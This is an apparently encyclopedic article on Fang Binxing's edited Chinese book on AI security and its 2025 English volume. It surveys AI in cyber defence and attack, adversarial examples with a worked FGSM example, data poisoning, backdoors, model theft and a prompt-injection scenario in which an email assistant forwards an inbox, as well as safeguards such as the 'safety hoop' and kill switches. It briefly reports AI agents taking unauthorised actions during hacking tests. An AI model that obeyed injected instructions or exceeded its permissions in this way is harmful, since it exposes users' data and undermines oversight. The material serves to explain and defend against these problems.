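# Fang Binxing's edited book 人工智能安全 (Artificial Intelligence Security, 2020)

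## The book, its editor and its division of the subject

*人工智能安全* (*Rengong zhineng anquan*, "Artificial Intelligence Security") is a Chinese book about how artificial intelligence can defend computer networks, where AI systems are weak, and what harm they can do to people. The network-security engineer Fang Binxing edited it, and the Publishing House of Electronics Industry (电子工业出版社) in Beijing published it in 2020. In 2025 Springer published an English volume also edited by Fang, *Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety*.

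Fang was born in Harbin in 1960, earned his doctorate in computer science at the Harbin Institute of Technology and taught there. In 1999 he joined the national body that responds to attacks on Chinese computer networks, and from 2000 he was its director and chief engineer. In that post he oversaw the filtering and blocking technology known as the Great Firewall, and the press has called him its father ever since. He was later president of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications until 2013. The biographical note on Fang that accompanies the Springer volume doesn't mention the firewall. It lists him as an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, senior chief scientist of China Electronics Corporation, honorary president of a cyberspace institute at Guangzhou University and chief academic adviser to the computer science college of the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen.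 He also chairs a national society for Chinese information processing and a standards committee on network and information security. He has worked more on networks than on machine learning, which may be why the English volume covers the defence of networks before the faults of AI systems.

### Two editions

Little about the 2020 book is on public record. A later Chinese book with the same title, *人工智能安全(精装版)* (the suffix means "hardcover edition"), cites Fang's book with its editor, city, publisher and year. The length and contributors of Fang's book remain unknown.

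The Springer volume is better documented. It has 378 pages plus fifteen of front matter, with fifty illustrations, and the Australian bookseller Abbey's dates it to 30 July 2025. Fang is the last of four authors on the chapter *AI Security* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and he co-wrote the closing chapter, *The Future of AI Security* (Gu and Fang, 2025). The affiliations listed on both chapters are the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen and Guangzhou University, the two universities where Fang holds posts.

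Tencent's reading service also has a preview of a book called *人工智能安全*. The preview doesn't name an editor, but its reference lists suggest that it is very probably from Fang's book. One list has 149 entries on the history and technology of AI, and the other has 112 on national AI strategies and standards. The first two chapters of the Springer volume cover the same subjects. The lists also share several entries, including the American SELF DRIVE Act, a European Parliament draft on civil law for robots and China's 2017 national plan for AI, so they very likely belong to one book. Their dates fit publication in 2020. The preview can't be from the later hardcover, whose references run to December 2022 and include Fang's book. This evidence falls short of proof, because two books can share a title and open with the same kind of survey.

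If the identification is right, the lists also show when the chapters were written. Whoever compiled the strategies list accessed nearly all its web sources between 27 November and 5 December 2019. The history list was compiled later, with citation counts taken from Google Scholar on 16 January 2020 and a last access date of 2 March 2020. The newest language model in that list is BERT, which Google released in 2018. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, so these chapters were written just before large language models came to dominate the field.

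It is less clear whether the Springer volume is a translation, a revision or a new book. Neither Springer nor the booksellers call it a translation. Abbey's gives its language as Chinese, while the German bookseller Sack lists the e-book as English and as a first edition. The Abbey's entry could be a mistake or could be left over from a Chinese original. No table of contents for the 2020 book is available, so only the two opening chapters can be compared, and their subjects agree. That agreement calls for some caution because it is also part of the evidence that the preview is Fang's.

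The chapter abstracts also hint at a Chinese original. Gu and colleagues' phrase "whether AI itself exist intrinsic security problems" follows Chinese grammar almost word for word, though a Chinese engineer writing directly in English could have produced it as easily as a translator. Large language models appear in neither abstract, which would be strange for a book newly written in 2025, but an abstract of a hundred words leaves out a great deal. On balance, the English volume looks like a translation or revision of the Chinese one. How much the text changed in five years is unknown, so claims in the English version can't safely be attributed to the Chinese.

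Springer recommends the volume to "researchers, practitioners, regulators and enthusiasts" in AI and cyberspace security. The bookseller Abbey's lists it for professionals, scholars and undergraduates, at a list price of $326.95, while Sack, another bookseller, gives only "Research" as the target group for the printed book. The library of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona catalogues the e-book under "Intelligent Technologies and Robotics". No statement of intended readers from the Chinese publisher has been found.

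### The chapters in order

Springer's listing names only five chapters. The first, "Overview of Artificial Intelligence Development", appears to be suitable for readers who know nothing about AI. Its Chinese reference list gives a better idea of its contents than the title does. The list begins with Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence and the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name. The next entries cover the expert systems of the 1970s, which encoded specialists' knowledge as rules, and Japan's failed Fifth Generation computer project. They are followed by works from three schools of AI: symbolic reasoning, neural networks, and the behaviour-based robotics of Rodney Brooks. The modern entries cover image recognition, machine-generated images and the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Many entries are about engineering, including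 software libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, compilers, and chips from Nvidia, Google and the Chinese firm Cambricon. The last entries deal with applications, from medical diagnosis to warfare, and with jobs.

The second chapter is "AI Development Strategies in Countries around the World". The first twenty-five entries in its Chinese reference list cover the United States, including White House reports, the 2018 defence strategy and the February 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI. The European Union, Germany, France, Britain, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and India follow. China's own documents run from the "Internet Plus" guidance of 2015 to an industrial catalogue of November 2019. Near the end, the list covers standards, with fifteen entries for one series of projects on the ethics of autonomous systems at the IEEE, the international engineers' association,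 and seven for work on bias, robustness and risk at the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The list also includes two Chinese white papers on AI security, from 2018 and 2019. If the chapter follows its references, it is a survey of policy in which security is one subject among many.

The third chapter, "Introduction to Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety", begins the book's main subject. In its description of the book, Springer promises an "architecture" of AI security and safety, which would naturally fit here, though only the chapter's title is public.

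Chapter four, "AI for Security", covers the use of AI in cyberspace security. In chapter five, "AI Security" (pages 121 to 140), Gu and colleagues sort the weaknesses inside an AI system into data, framework, algorithm, model and operation.

No available listing gives the titles or number of chapters in the 208 pages after page 140, which make up more than half the book. Springer's description includes topics that the five listed titles do not cover, and most of them presumably belong in these pages: AI safety, an ethical code, the "AI actant" (a system that acts in the world and can therefore do harm there), a "safety hoop" to keep such a system under human control, and methods for testing it. The description also mentions a discussion of cutting-edge AI technologies. The order and length of these parts are unknown.

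The closing chapter, "The Future of AI Security", takes up pages 349 to 378. In their abstract, Gu and Fang ask whether advances in information technology will ever completely solve the problems of AI security, how to prevent and control threats to safety, and where attention should go next. They promise their "humble opinions" on control, but the abstract does not include answers to these questions.

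### One Chinese word and three English labels

The word *anquan* (安全) in the 2020 book's title covers both security, meaning protection against attackers, and safety, meaning protection against harm from the system itself. A Chinese writer can leave the difference to context, but an English translator has to choose a word, and the choice is not always consistent. In *人工智能内生安全治理及发展趋势研究* (Gui Changni, 2024), a paper on AI governance, *anquan* is translated as "Safety" in the English title and as "security" in the abstract's phrase "endogenous security".

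Fang's English volume divides the field into three parts. "AI for security" means using AI to protect cyberspace. "AI security" means the weaknesses inside an AI system, which Gu and colleagues also call "intrinsic security". "AI safety" means the harm an AI system causes to people and things outside it, which Chinese writers often call derivative security (衍生安全). Other Chinese engineers use 内生安全, a term close to "intrinsic security", for a different idea, designing systems that keep working even when an attacker finds a flaw in them.

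A self-driving car, an example not taken from the book, shows how the parts differ. A manufacturer might run a model that monitors the messages its cars receive and picks out those sent by an intruder. Whether the model catches intruders is a question of AI for security, because the AI is used to protect the cars. The answer does not depend on how well the cars drive.

Someone might put a few stickers on a stop sign so that the model that reads road signs misreads it as a speed limit sign. The altered sign is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly and on purpose to make a model misclassify it. Someone might also have tampered with the training images, which is data poisoning. Or there might be a bug in the framework, the software library used to build and run the model. These are questions of AI security because in each case the fault lies in the system.

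AI safety begins at the bumper. Will the car hit a pedestrian, and can a person still stop it if it is about to?

If stickers on a road sign fool a car's model and the car runs someone over, the misread sign belongs to AI security and the injury to AI safety. One practical reason to separate them is that making the model harder to fool is different work from making sure a fooled car still brakes, and the second is necessary however well the first is done. But a reader who wants to follow one accident from cause to consequence needs two parts of the book.

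The English labels can also mislead. English speakers ordinarily distinguish security from safety by whether there is an attacker, but Gu and colleagues distinguish them by where the trouble lies. They count any vulnerable part of an AI system as a matter of AI security, and their definition does not mention an attacker. Suppose the car's model fails at night because nearly all its training images were taken by day. Many English-speaking researchers would call this a safety problem because no attacker is involved. Under the definition of Gu and colleagues, it looks like a weakness in the data, and so a problem of AI security. Gu and Fang use the label even more broadly in the closing chapter, which has "AI Security" in its title but discusses the future of both security and safety, much as *anquan* would have allowed them to do in Chinese.

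## AI in cyber defence and attack, and the weaknesses of AI systems

### Which defensive tasks go to AI

There is no record of which defensive tasks the chapter "AI for Security" gives to AI. The nearest substitute is *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Cyberspace Security Defense* (2021), an article by Jia, Fang, Gu Zhaoquan and one other author. It cites the 2020 book for a distinction between AI's "enabling effect" (赋能效应), which strengthens security, and its "accompanying effect" (伴生效应), which brings new security problems. This distinction is one of the few ideas a reader can trace to the book. The rest of the article shows how Fang and his colleagues thought about the subject at the time, but the chapter may not contain the same ideas.

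A traditional intrusion detector compares network traffic and log files with rules that describe known attacks. Jia and colleagues argue that this works badly on large amounts of data and that rules rarely catch complicated attacks. A learning system instead picks up the patterns from examples. Jia and colleagues say that one such system, AI2, built by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the start-up PatternEx, correctly predicted over 85% of attacks, but they give no false-alarm rate. On a network that logs millions of harmless events a day, a detector that wrongly flags one in a thousand produces thousands of false alarms that someone has to check.

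A malware classifier can examine a file without running it, looking at its text strings, its signature and the order in which it calls on the operating system. Or it can run the file and watch how much memory and processor time it uses, what it sends over the network and whether it tries to stay on the machine. A neural network then classifies the file. The article also describes a detector for malicious scripts in PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows, which treats each script as text. The article reports that the detector greatly raised the detection rate, but gives no figure.

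Most of the article describes a more ambitious system, a "network security knowledge brain" (网络安全知识大脑). It links three databases, which cover an organisation's machines and software, known flaws, and known attacks. If the first database shows that a server runs a program without the latest patch, and the second lists a flaw in that program, the system infers that the server has the flaw. The system also records a time and place for each fact, because a server that was vulnerable in March might no longer be vulnerable in May.

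The system is meant to catch attacks that unfold in many small steps, perhaps weeks apart and from different addresses. It tries to join separate alarms into one chain, using their order, timing and network addresses. Where a detector has missed a step, the system fills it in. This helps when the attack is real, but it could also turn unrelated alarms into an attack that never happened. Jia and colleagues propose calculating how probable each chain is and checking the results against simulated attacks, but they report no trial.

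Neither the article nor the published abstracts mention content filtering among the tasks, though one might expect it given Fang's career. The closest tasks in the literature of the time are the filtering of mail and websites. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *人工智能赋能网络安全应用* ("Applications of AI to network security"), reviewed more than seventy papers from the previous five years and sorted them under network intrusion, malware, phishing sites and spam. A chapter on AI for security written in 2020 very likely covers intrusion and malware. It is unclear whether Fang's also covers the filtering of what people write and read.

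### Attackers with AI

Nothing public shows whether the chapter also covers attackers' use of AI, but Fang has worked on the subject. *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Attacks* (Fang, Shi and colleagues, 2021), whose first reference is also the 2020 book, describes large denial-of-service attacks that run without human direction, deceptive messages tailored to their victims, and malicious code aimed at particular targets.

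Attackers' use of AI doesn't fit neatly into the book's three-part division. It protects nobody, so it isn't AI for security in the book's sense. The AI may also work perfectly, in which case it has no internal weakness to study. That leaves AI safety, since the harm falls on outsiders, but the system is doing exactly what its owner wants. Jia and colleagues use a broader category, the "accompanying effect", which includes both the malicious use of AI and the fragility of AI.

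The book's examples vary in quality. In 2016 the program Mayhem competed against fourteen human teams at the DEF CON hacking contest in Las Vegas and was at one point ahead of two of them. In 2018 IBM researchers demonstrated DeepLocker, malware containing a neural network. Analysts can usually work out the target of ordinary malware by examining its code. DeepLocker unlocks its harmful part only when its network recognises the target, so even someone with all the code can't tell what the target is or what will happen to it. The Mirai attack of October 2016 is a weaker example because it didn't need AI. Mirai took over cameras and other household devices by trying factory-set passwords.

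Fang and colleagues also anticipated attacks that adapt to their surroundings, coordinate among many machines and evolve by themselves. In early 2024, about four years after the book came out, Microsoft reported that it had not yet observed any especially novel attack that relied on AI, according to *打造强大安全护盾* ("Building a strong security shield") by the network-equipment company Cisco (2026). At the time, well-resourced hacking groups were using language models to do research, translate, get help with code and design deceptive messages.

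In early 2026, Cisco reports, leading developers began to restrict access to their most advanced models because of the security risk. Cisco tested its own defences with two of these models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and then revised its assumptions about what an attacker can do. Cisco sells security products and so has reasons to warn of threats, but developers lose customers when they hold back their best product, so their decision is harder to explain as marketing. In China, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *人工智能赋能网络空间安全* ("AI for cybersecurity"), describe intelligent attacks as increasingly covert and quick to change. Jia and colleagues had already listed growing concealment among their five new risks in 2021, and that diagnosis has held up better than some of the examples.

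### Data, framework, algorithm, model, operation

Chapter five of the English volume covers the weaknesses of AI systems, which any defence built on AI can also have. Gu and colleagues discuss the five layers in twenty pages, about four for each, so the chapter can't be much more than an introduction. Its abstract mentions no specific attack or defence.

For those, the best guide from the period is *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* ("AI security framework"; Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2020). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute, led the work, and contributors included Baidu, Tencent and the security company 360.

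The data layer holds the examples from which a system learns. An attacker might poison a spam filter by feeding it junk mail labelled as genuine until it lets junk through. Wei and colleagues credit Stanford researchers with first proving, in 2017, that such poisoning works on deep neural networks. The usual defence is to record where data came from and remove suspicious items before training. Data can also be bad without any attacker. The framework oddly cites collections such as CIFAR-100-LT and ImageNet-LT as widely used data that turned out to be badly unbalanced, although researchers made these "long-tailed" (LT) collections unbalanced on purpose, to study the problem.

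AI frameworks have bugs like any other software. In September 2020 the security company 360 disclosed 24 of the 37 flaws in Google's TensorFlow then listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. By 20 November it had found over a hundred more in components on which such frameworks depend. As with other software, the remedy is to look for flaws, patch them, and check a model file before loading it. Framework flaws matter because a single one in a popular framework exposes every system built on it. The reference list in the first chapter of *人工智能安全* stops six months before 360's disclosure, so the book may have missed the best example of the framework flaws it covers.

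The abstract doesn't explain how an algorithm differs from a model. In common usage, the algorithm is the procedure by which a system learns and computes, and the model is the trained product, a file of learned numbers. Wei and colleagues treat resistance to adversarial examples as a matter of algorithm security, which makes sense because the weakness comes from the way neural networks learn, not from one faulty file. It is unknown how Gu and colleagues classify it.

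### How an adversarial example works

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google published the standard recipe in 2014. Researchers call it the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here x is the original input, written as a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel, and x′ is the altered input. J is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is compared with the correct label. ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Each entry gives how steeply the loss rises when the corresponding input number increases slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction: +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The attacker chooses a small positive number, ε (epsilon), and moves every input number by that amount in whichever direction makes the answer worse.

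A simple made-up example, not from the book, shows the arithmetic. Suppose a malware detector takes three measurements of a file, multiplies them by the weights 2, −1 and 3, and adds up the results. It labels the file "malicious" if the total is above zero and "harmless" if it is below. The file is malicious, so the loss rises as the total falls. To lower the total, the attacker subtracts 0.05 from the first and third measurements, which have positive weights, and adds 0.05 to the second, which has a negative weight.

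| Weight | Original input | Contribution | Altered input | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.55 | −0.55 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| **Score** | | **+0.2** | | **−0.1** |

The score drops by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.3, and the label changes to "harmless". With only three inputs, the attacker has to change each by more than 0.033 to get this result. An image can have hundreds of thousands of inputs, and the effects of small changes to them add up, so a change too faint for a person to notice can be enough.

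The malware classifiers used in AI for security can themselves be attacked, so they are also a concern of AI security. Malware is harder to alter than a picture because the program still has to run afterwards. Attackers also rarely know the detector's weights, which they need to calculate the gradient. Jia and colleagues describe ways around both obstacles. One method breeds variants of a malicious PDF file, keeping its harmful behaviour, until a variant passes as harmless. Another, MalGAN, trains a substitute to imitate the real detector, and malware generated to fool the substitute also gets past the original. Huawei's *AI安全白皮书* ("AI security white paper") likewise warns that attacks carry over easily from one model to another.

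The best-known defence is adversarial training, which adds altered inputs, correctly labelled, to the training data. Other defences try to detect altered inputs when they arrive. "Feature squeezing", which Wei and colleagues describe, reduces the number of colours in an image, smooths it, and runs the model on both the original and the simplified version. If the two outputs differ widely, the system treats the image as an attack. But an attacker who knows about the squeezing can look for changes that survive it. In *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of more than 300 works, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) still rate adversarial training as the most effective defence for image models, and find that many defences fail against attackers who adapt to them.

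### The trained model and the running system

Trained models are valuable, and Huawei notes that an attacker can extract one, or information about its data, by sending it many queries. Jia and colleagues outline one version of the attack, in which the attacker trains several imitations of the target model and uses them to learn how a model's answers differ between records it was trained on and records it was not. The attacker can then test whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the target's training data. To counter such attacks, the Chinese AI companies iFlytek and SenseTime limit how many queries a user may send per day and per second. This slows attackers down, but a persistent one can open more accounts.

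Someone may also plant a backdoor in a model, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a secret trigger. Normal tests won't reveal the backdoor because they don't include the trigger. One detection method calculates, for each possible label, the smallest change that would make the model give that label to all inputs with other labels. If one label needs an unusually small change, that change is probably the trigger. Wei and colleagues point out that this method takes a lot of computation and fails when the trigger is large or the backdoor has several target labels.

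The last layer, operation, covers the system in use. It is the hardest to define, because almost every attack takes effect while the system is running. Wei and colleagues map risks over a system's life, from first idea to disposal, and place adversarial examples, backdoors and model theft all in the running stage. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a well-known failure in operation. In March 2016 Twitter users taught it to post abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. The usual precautions are access controls, constant monitoring, and separating a system's functions so that a fault in one doesn't bring down the rest.

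### What the layers catch and what they miss

The scheme's layers show where to look for a weakness, which makes them useful for assigning work. The people who collect data can check its origin, and the people who maintain the framework can patch it. But the layers don't show how an attack moves between them. A backdoor may enter through the data, sit in the model for a year and be triggered in operation, and it is then unclear who should deal with it.

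Other classifications divide these weaknesses differently from Fang's five categories. Wei and colleagues cover much the same ground in four parts (business, algorithm, data and platform), and put protection against model theft under the algorithm. Jiang and colleagues sort intrinsic security by type of failure: adversarial vulnerability, poor robustness, hallucination (a model's confident false statements) and lack of interpretability. They have no separate category for flaws in the software framework, and they place privacy outside intrinsic security on the grounds that the people harmed are outside the system. Their newer list suits language models better, but Fang's is more useful to an engineer dealing with unpatched flaws in a framework such as TensorFlow.

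Language models are the main test for a scheme from 2020. Suppose an assistant can read a user's email and send messages, and a stranger sends the user an email that includes a line telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox. The assistant receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text, in which nothing reliably separates instructions from material to read, so it may obey the stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

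The usual remedies for the five layers would not detect this attack, which can succeed even when the training data is clean, the framework patched and the model file genuine. Unlike the attack in the formula above, it needs no gradient and no tiny ε, and a person could easily read the malicious line. The model has followed an instruction, as its developers trained it to do, and hasn't misclassified anything in the ordinary sense. The attack could be classified under "algorithm" or "operation", but the label wouldn't help anyone stop it.

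The 2020 edition's omission of this problem is understandable, because the newest language model it covered was probably BERT, which didn't take instructions. The omission would be harder to excuse in the 2025 edition. Fang's promised discussion of cutting-edge technologies could cover the problem, but whether it does is unknown.

Later Chinese work has mostly kept the old categories and added to them. 360's *大模型安全漏洞报告* ("Report on security flaws in large models") still begins at the model layer with poisoning, backdoors and adversarial attacks. Ji's lecture slides *专题2：人工智能安全* (2026), from a course at Zhejiang University, cover poisoning, adversarial examples and model theft, then discuss large models in a separate part.

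Defences have been slower to mature. In 2020 Wei and colleagues at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology judged that most AI security technology was still in academic research or small trials. The academy's 2026 report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research report on AI security governance"), describes defences as still exploratory and testing as harder than before.

Many of the current practical measures belong to operation, the vaguest of Fang's layers. Jiang and colleagues recommend that organisations attack their own systems before release, log attempted prompt injections, track how often attacks succeed and have a procedure for incidents. A simpler measure is to limit what the system may do. For example, an assistant without permission to send email can't forward the user's inbox, even if it receives a stranger's message with instructions to do so.

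## Harm from AI systems that act, and the book's ethics and governance

### The AI actant

The main concept in this part of the book is the "AI actant" (人工智能行为体, or AIA), an AI system that acts in the world and can therefore do harm there. For example, an assistant that forwards a user's inbox to a stranger harms a person outside the system, which in the book's terms is a question of AI safety. According to the publisher's description, Fang's English volume analyzes actants and their "possible security problems" in detail. The description doesn't define the term, so it is unclear exactly which systems count as actants.

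The Chinese word 行为体 means roughly "behaving entity". Chinese scholars of international relations use it for states and armed groups, which English speakers would call "actors". Chinese computer scientists usually call an AI agent a 智能体, or "intelligent entity", so Fang's term replaces "intelligent" with "behaving". "Actant" is an unusual English word for it, which literary theorists and sociologists use for anything, human or not, that plays a part in events.

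Fang's term "actant" covers a self-driving car, which chooses its own movements, but not a welding arm that repeats a fixed programme. The arm can kill a worker who steps too close, but its engineers know every movement in advance. "Robot" doesn't make this distinction, because a robot needn't contain any AI and few people would call a self-driving car a robot. The closest established term is "embodied intelligence" (具身智能). Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *具身智能安全* ("The safety of embodied intelligence"), a report on a meeting of the China Computer Federation, define it as AI that perceives and acts through a physical body, and their examples include robot arms and self-driving cars. They focus on how such a system learns by interacting with its surroundings, while Fang's term emphasises what the system can do to others.

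The difference between "actant" and "agent" is less clear. An agent picks its own steps towards a goal, and it can do so entirely in software. A program that plays chess against itself is an agent but doesn't endanger anyone, so "actant" is a useful term for systems whose choices affect other people. The term is harder to apply to Manus, which was released in March 2025. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025), a Stanford University project's guide to Chinese discussion of agentic AI, describes Manus as going beyond conversation to take actions on a user's behalf. Manus has no body, so whether it is an actant depends on whether acting on other computers counts as acting in the world.

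### When an actant becomes dangerous

Fang gave his opinion of the dangers in a talk, *人工智能安全之我见* ("My view of AI security"), which the Chinese outlet 图灵人工智能 ("Turing AI") posted on 15 June 2020. The later hardcover, *人工智能安全(精装版)*, cites the talk. The conditions under which Fang thinks AI could endanger people remain unconfirmed.

The definition of an actant implies that the system must have the power to act. An engineer can measure part of that power in a moving machine by calculating its kinetic energy. In an example that isn't from the book, a delivery robot that weighs 50 kilograms and moves at 2 metres per second has ½ × 50 × 2² = 100 joules of kinetic energy. A car of 1,500 kilograms moving at 20 metres per second has 300,000 joules, three thousand times as much. The calculation doesn't require knowing what the machine is trying to do or how it decides.

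A Chinese paper from the following year looks for the danger elsewhere. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical countermeasures for security risks of artificial general intelligence"), write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a single set of systems that can handle many kinds of task. Among the co-authors are Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University and chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Huang had been writing about superintelligence since 2015, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*

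Liu and colleagues trace the risk to three sources. The first is that people can't explain how the models decide. If a diagnostic system works from factors nobody knows, a doctor can judge its reliability only from statistics. The second is that algorithms and hardware fail. A European rocket was lost because a number was too large for the hardware to hold, and a wrong assumption in automated trading briefly wiped more than a trillion dollars off American shares. The third is "uncontrollability of consciousness". They predict that an AGI will redesign itself repeatedly until people no longer understand it, and that consciousness will make it harder to control.

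The claim about consciousness is the weakest of these. People lost control of the rocket and the trading programs, and nobody supposes that either was conscious. Repeated self-redesign would be a problem whether or not the system was conscious, so the argument is stronger without this claim.

### The safety hoop

The book proposes a safeguard called the "safety hoop" (保险箍) to keep dangerous actants under human control. The publisher's description mentions the hoop but does not include the book's requirements for it or describe its form, which could be a device, software or a set of design rules.

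In the name, 保险 is the ordinary word for insurance and also for the safety catch on a gun. 箍 means a band or hoop, and would remind many Chinese readers of the golden band in the sixteenth-century novel *Journey to the West*. The Monkey King, who is far stronger than the monk he serves, wears the band on his head, and it tightens painfully when the monk recites a spell. If Fang had this story in mind, the hoop is a control that a weaker party holds over a stronger one, and it works regardless of what the stronger one wants.

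Two documents from the time show what a safeguard of this kind can require. China's trial regulations for testing self-driving cars on public roads, issued in April 2018, require a manual mode that the car can switch to immediately in any situation, and a test driver who stays in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots and civil law asks designers to build in obvious "kill switches". Both documents are in the reference list on national strategies in *人工智能安全*, so whoever wrote that chapter very probably knew them, but the hoop doesn't necessarily have the same requirements.

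An external safeguard is useful because it doesn't depend on getting the machine's values right first. A brake works whether the car's model is trained well or badly, and an inspector can test the brake without understanding the model. This matters most when people can't see why a system decides as it does, a problem Liu and colleagues point out.

The main difficulty is that people may react too slowly. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 56 metres in the two seconds a driver might need to take over. Automated trading leaves even less time. A hoop for fast systems would therefore have to trigger itself, so its designers would have to specify in advance what counts as dangerous. That brings back some of the problem of values that the hoop was supposed to avoid. Stopping can also be dangerous. A car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway or a surgical robot that freezes during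 an operation may kill someone even if the safeguard worked as intended.

### Human values as the alternative

Liu and colleagues want to give AGI human values so that it would choose not to harm people. They begin with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's four ways of choosing a machine's motives. Its makers could write the rules or goals directly. They could give it modest goals, so that it limits itself to a narrow range of actions. They could start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent. Or they could specify only a procedure by which the machine works out its own standards.

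The paper describes two problems with written goals. A machine told to make people smile might make them happy, or it might stimulate their facial muscles. It is also impossible to list the right motive for every situation, because the list would be infinitely long. The paper therefore considers two learning methods. An evolutionary algorithm could produce rules at random, score them and discard those with low scores. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, could let values build up as the system deals with successive problems.

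Both methods need someone to decide what earns a high score, and anyone who could write that scoring rule would already have solved much of the problem. Liu and colleagues also concede that human values come from millions of years of evolution and suit the human brain. They conclude that only whole-brain emulation could reproduce the mechanism behind them. This would mean scanning a brain in fine detail, turning the scan into a model and running it on a computer, which nobody can do for a human brain. Emulation was therefore no use for the systems of 2021, but engineers could already fit those with a brake or an off switch.

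But Liu and colleagues don't rely on values alone. They would add explicit rules to the part of the system that chooses actions, so that each action is checked separately. They would also monitor the AGI as it runs, using "trusted computing", a technique for verifying that a computer is behaving as expected. If the AGI's behaviour drifted from acceptable values, something outside the system would interrupt it. This closely resembles a safety hoop. The paper may disagree with Fang's approach mainly about how much an external check can achieve by itself once a system is more capable than its human supervisors.

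The paper is also inconsistent about how independent an AGI should be. It recommends research into "meta-learning", which would let AI pick up new knowledge automatically, but concludes that AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative.

### Assessing an actant

Fang's English volume also promises "assessment and detection methods" for actants. "Detection" may be a translation of 检测, which can mean either detecting something or testing it. Testing here would mean checking whether a known machine is safe, rather than, for example, finding out that an account on a network belongs to an AI. Testing fits better with "assessment" and with a safeguard that somebody would have to certify.

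Liu and colleagues propose to assess AGI by capability, motivation and behaviour. For capability, they borrow the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of human skills as a landscape, where higher ground represents skills that are harder for computers and rising water represents what computers can already do. The point to watch for is when the water reaches AI design, because people would then no longer be writing the algorithms. For motivation, they ask whether a system that surpasses people in every ability would go on obeying them. They treat behaviour as a "principal-agent" problem, the economist's name for the difficulty of delegating work to someone with plans of their own.

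None of the three has a scale or a pass mark, so this is a list of topics more than a test. The most useful point is Liu and colleagues' argument that watching an AGI in early trials can't show whether it will be reliable later, since it may adapt its strategy to its circumstances. This applies to any method that certifies an actant by observing it. It applies much less to a machine's physical limits. A delivery robot whose motor limits it to 2 metres per second will still have that limit next year, however much its software learns.

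### Harm through text and networks

Physical limits help only against physical harm. Under the European Parliament's 2017 resolution, a "smart robot" must have at least some physical support. If Fang's definition has a similar requirement, it leaves out much of what people now worry about.

On 4 August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported nineteen unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled tests of their hacking skills. The agents needed no moving parts to take these actions. Dong (2026) notes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that they ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI and that the tests caused no known harm.

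Chinese definitions of loss of control have the same difficulty. Li (2025), a scholar of military law, compared several in *人工智能风险相关术语研究(二)* ("Glossary research on AI risks, part II"), which Tsinghua University published. Li's own definition covers any AI system that fails to pursue the goals people intended, or whose operation people can't effectively supervise and interrupt, and doesn't mention a body. But Li also quotes a Chinese white paper on AI agents that ties "behavioural" loss of control to "unpredictable physical consequences". Another entry in the glossary concerns extremists who learn from an AI system how to build nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons. That case is hard to fit into any theory of actants, because the AI only supplies text and a person acts on it.

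Chinese financial regulators had already imposed what is in effect a hoop on one kind of system without a body, investment software. Their April 2018 guidance on asset management, also in the reference list of *人工智能安全*, requires firms to intervene manually when flaws in the software set off herd behaviour and disturb the market. The firm must then adjust the software or shut it down.

Fang has spent most of his career on attacks that travel through networks, so it would be surprising if he thought only moving machines could act. But if sending a message counts as acting, every email assistant is an actant, and an inspector who can measure a robot's weight and speed has no equivalent measurement for a program. Engineers can apply the narrow reading, which covers only moving machines, using physical measurements. The broad reading fits the systems of 2026 better, but safeguards based on it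 would have to limit permissions and data as well as force.

### The ethical code

The publisher promises an "in-depth study on the ethical code of AI security and safety", but it is unclear whether Fang and his colleagues propose a code or examine existing ones. Chinese nouns have no plural and no article, so the original phrase could easily have meant "ethical codes".

A code can also address two different audiences. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the best-known rules in this field, are instructions to the machine. The 2018 white paper on AI security from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology traces public concern about the ethics of AI from Asimov in 1942 to warnings by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in 2017 (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2019). Liu and colleagues show why instructions to the machine are difficult. The first law forbids a robot to harm a human,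 but they ask how to weigh one harm against another, how to define "harm" and "human", and why the law should ignore animals and digital minds.

In 2017 the European Parliament instead treated Asimov's laws as directed at the people who design, build and operate robots. Liu and colleagues likewise call for codes of conduct for researchers and programmers. Fang's safety hoop suits a code for people, because a person can have a duty to install a safeguard and can lose a licence for failing to, whether or not the machine understands anything.

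The strategies chapter refers to at least two sets of ethical guidance for people. The IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* puts human well-being first, and the European Union's April 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI list human agency and oversight as their first requirement. The chapter's reference list includes no Chinese guidance, although a group of Beijing institutions published AI principles in May 2019 and a national expert committee published its own in June, six months before most of the list was compiled. The ethics part of the book, which would have its own references, may well discuss these principles.

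### National strategies and standards

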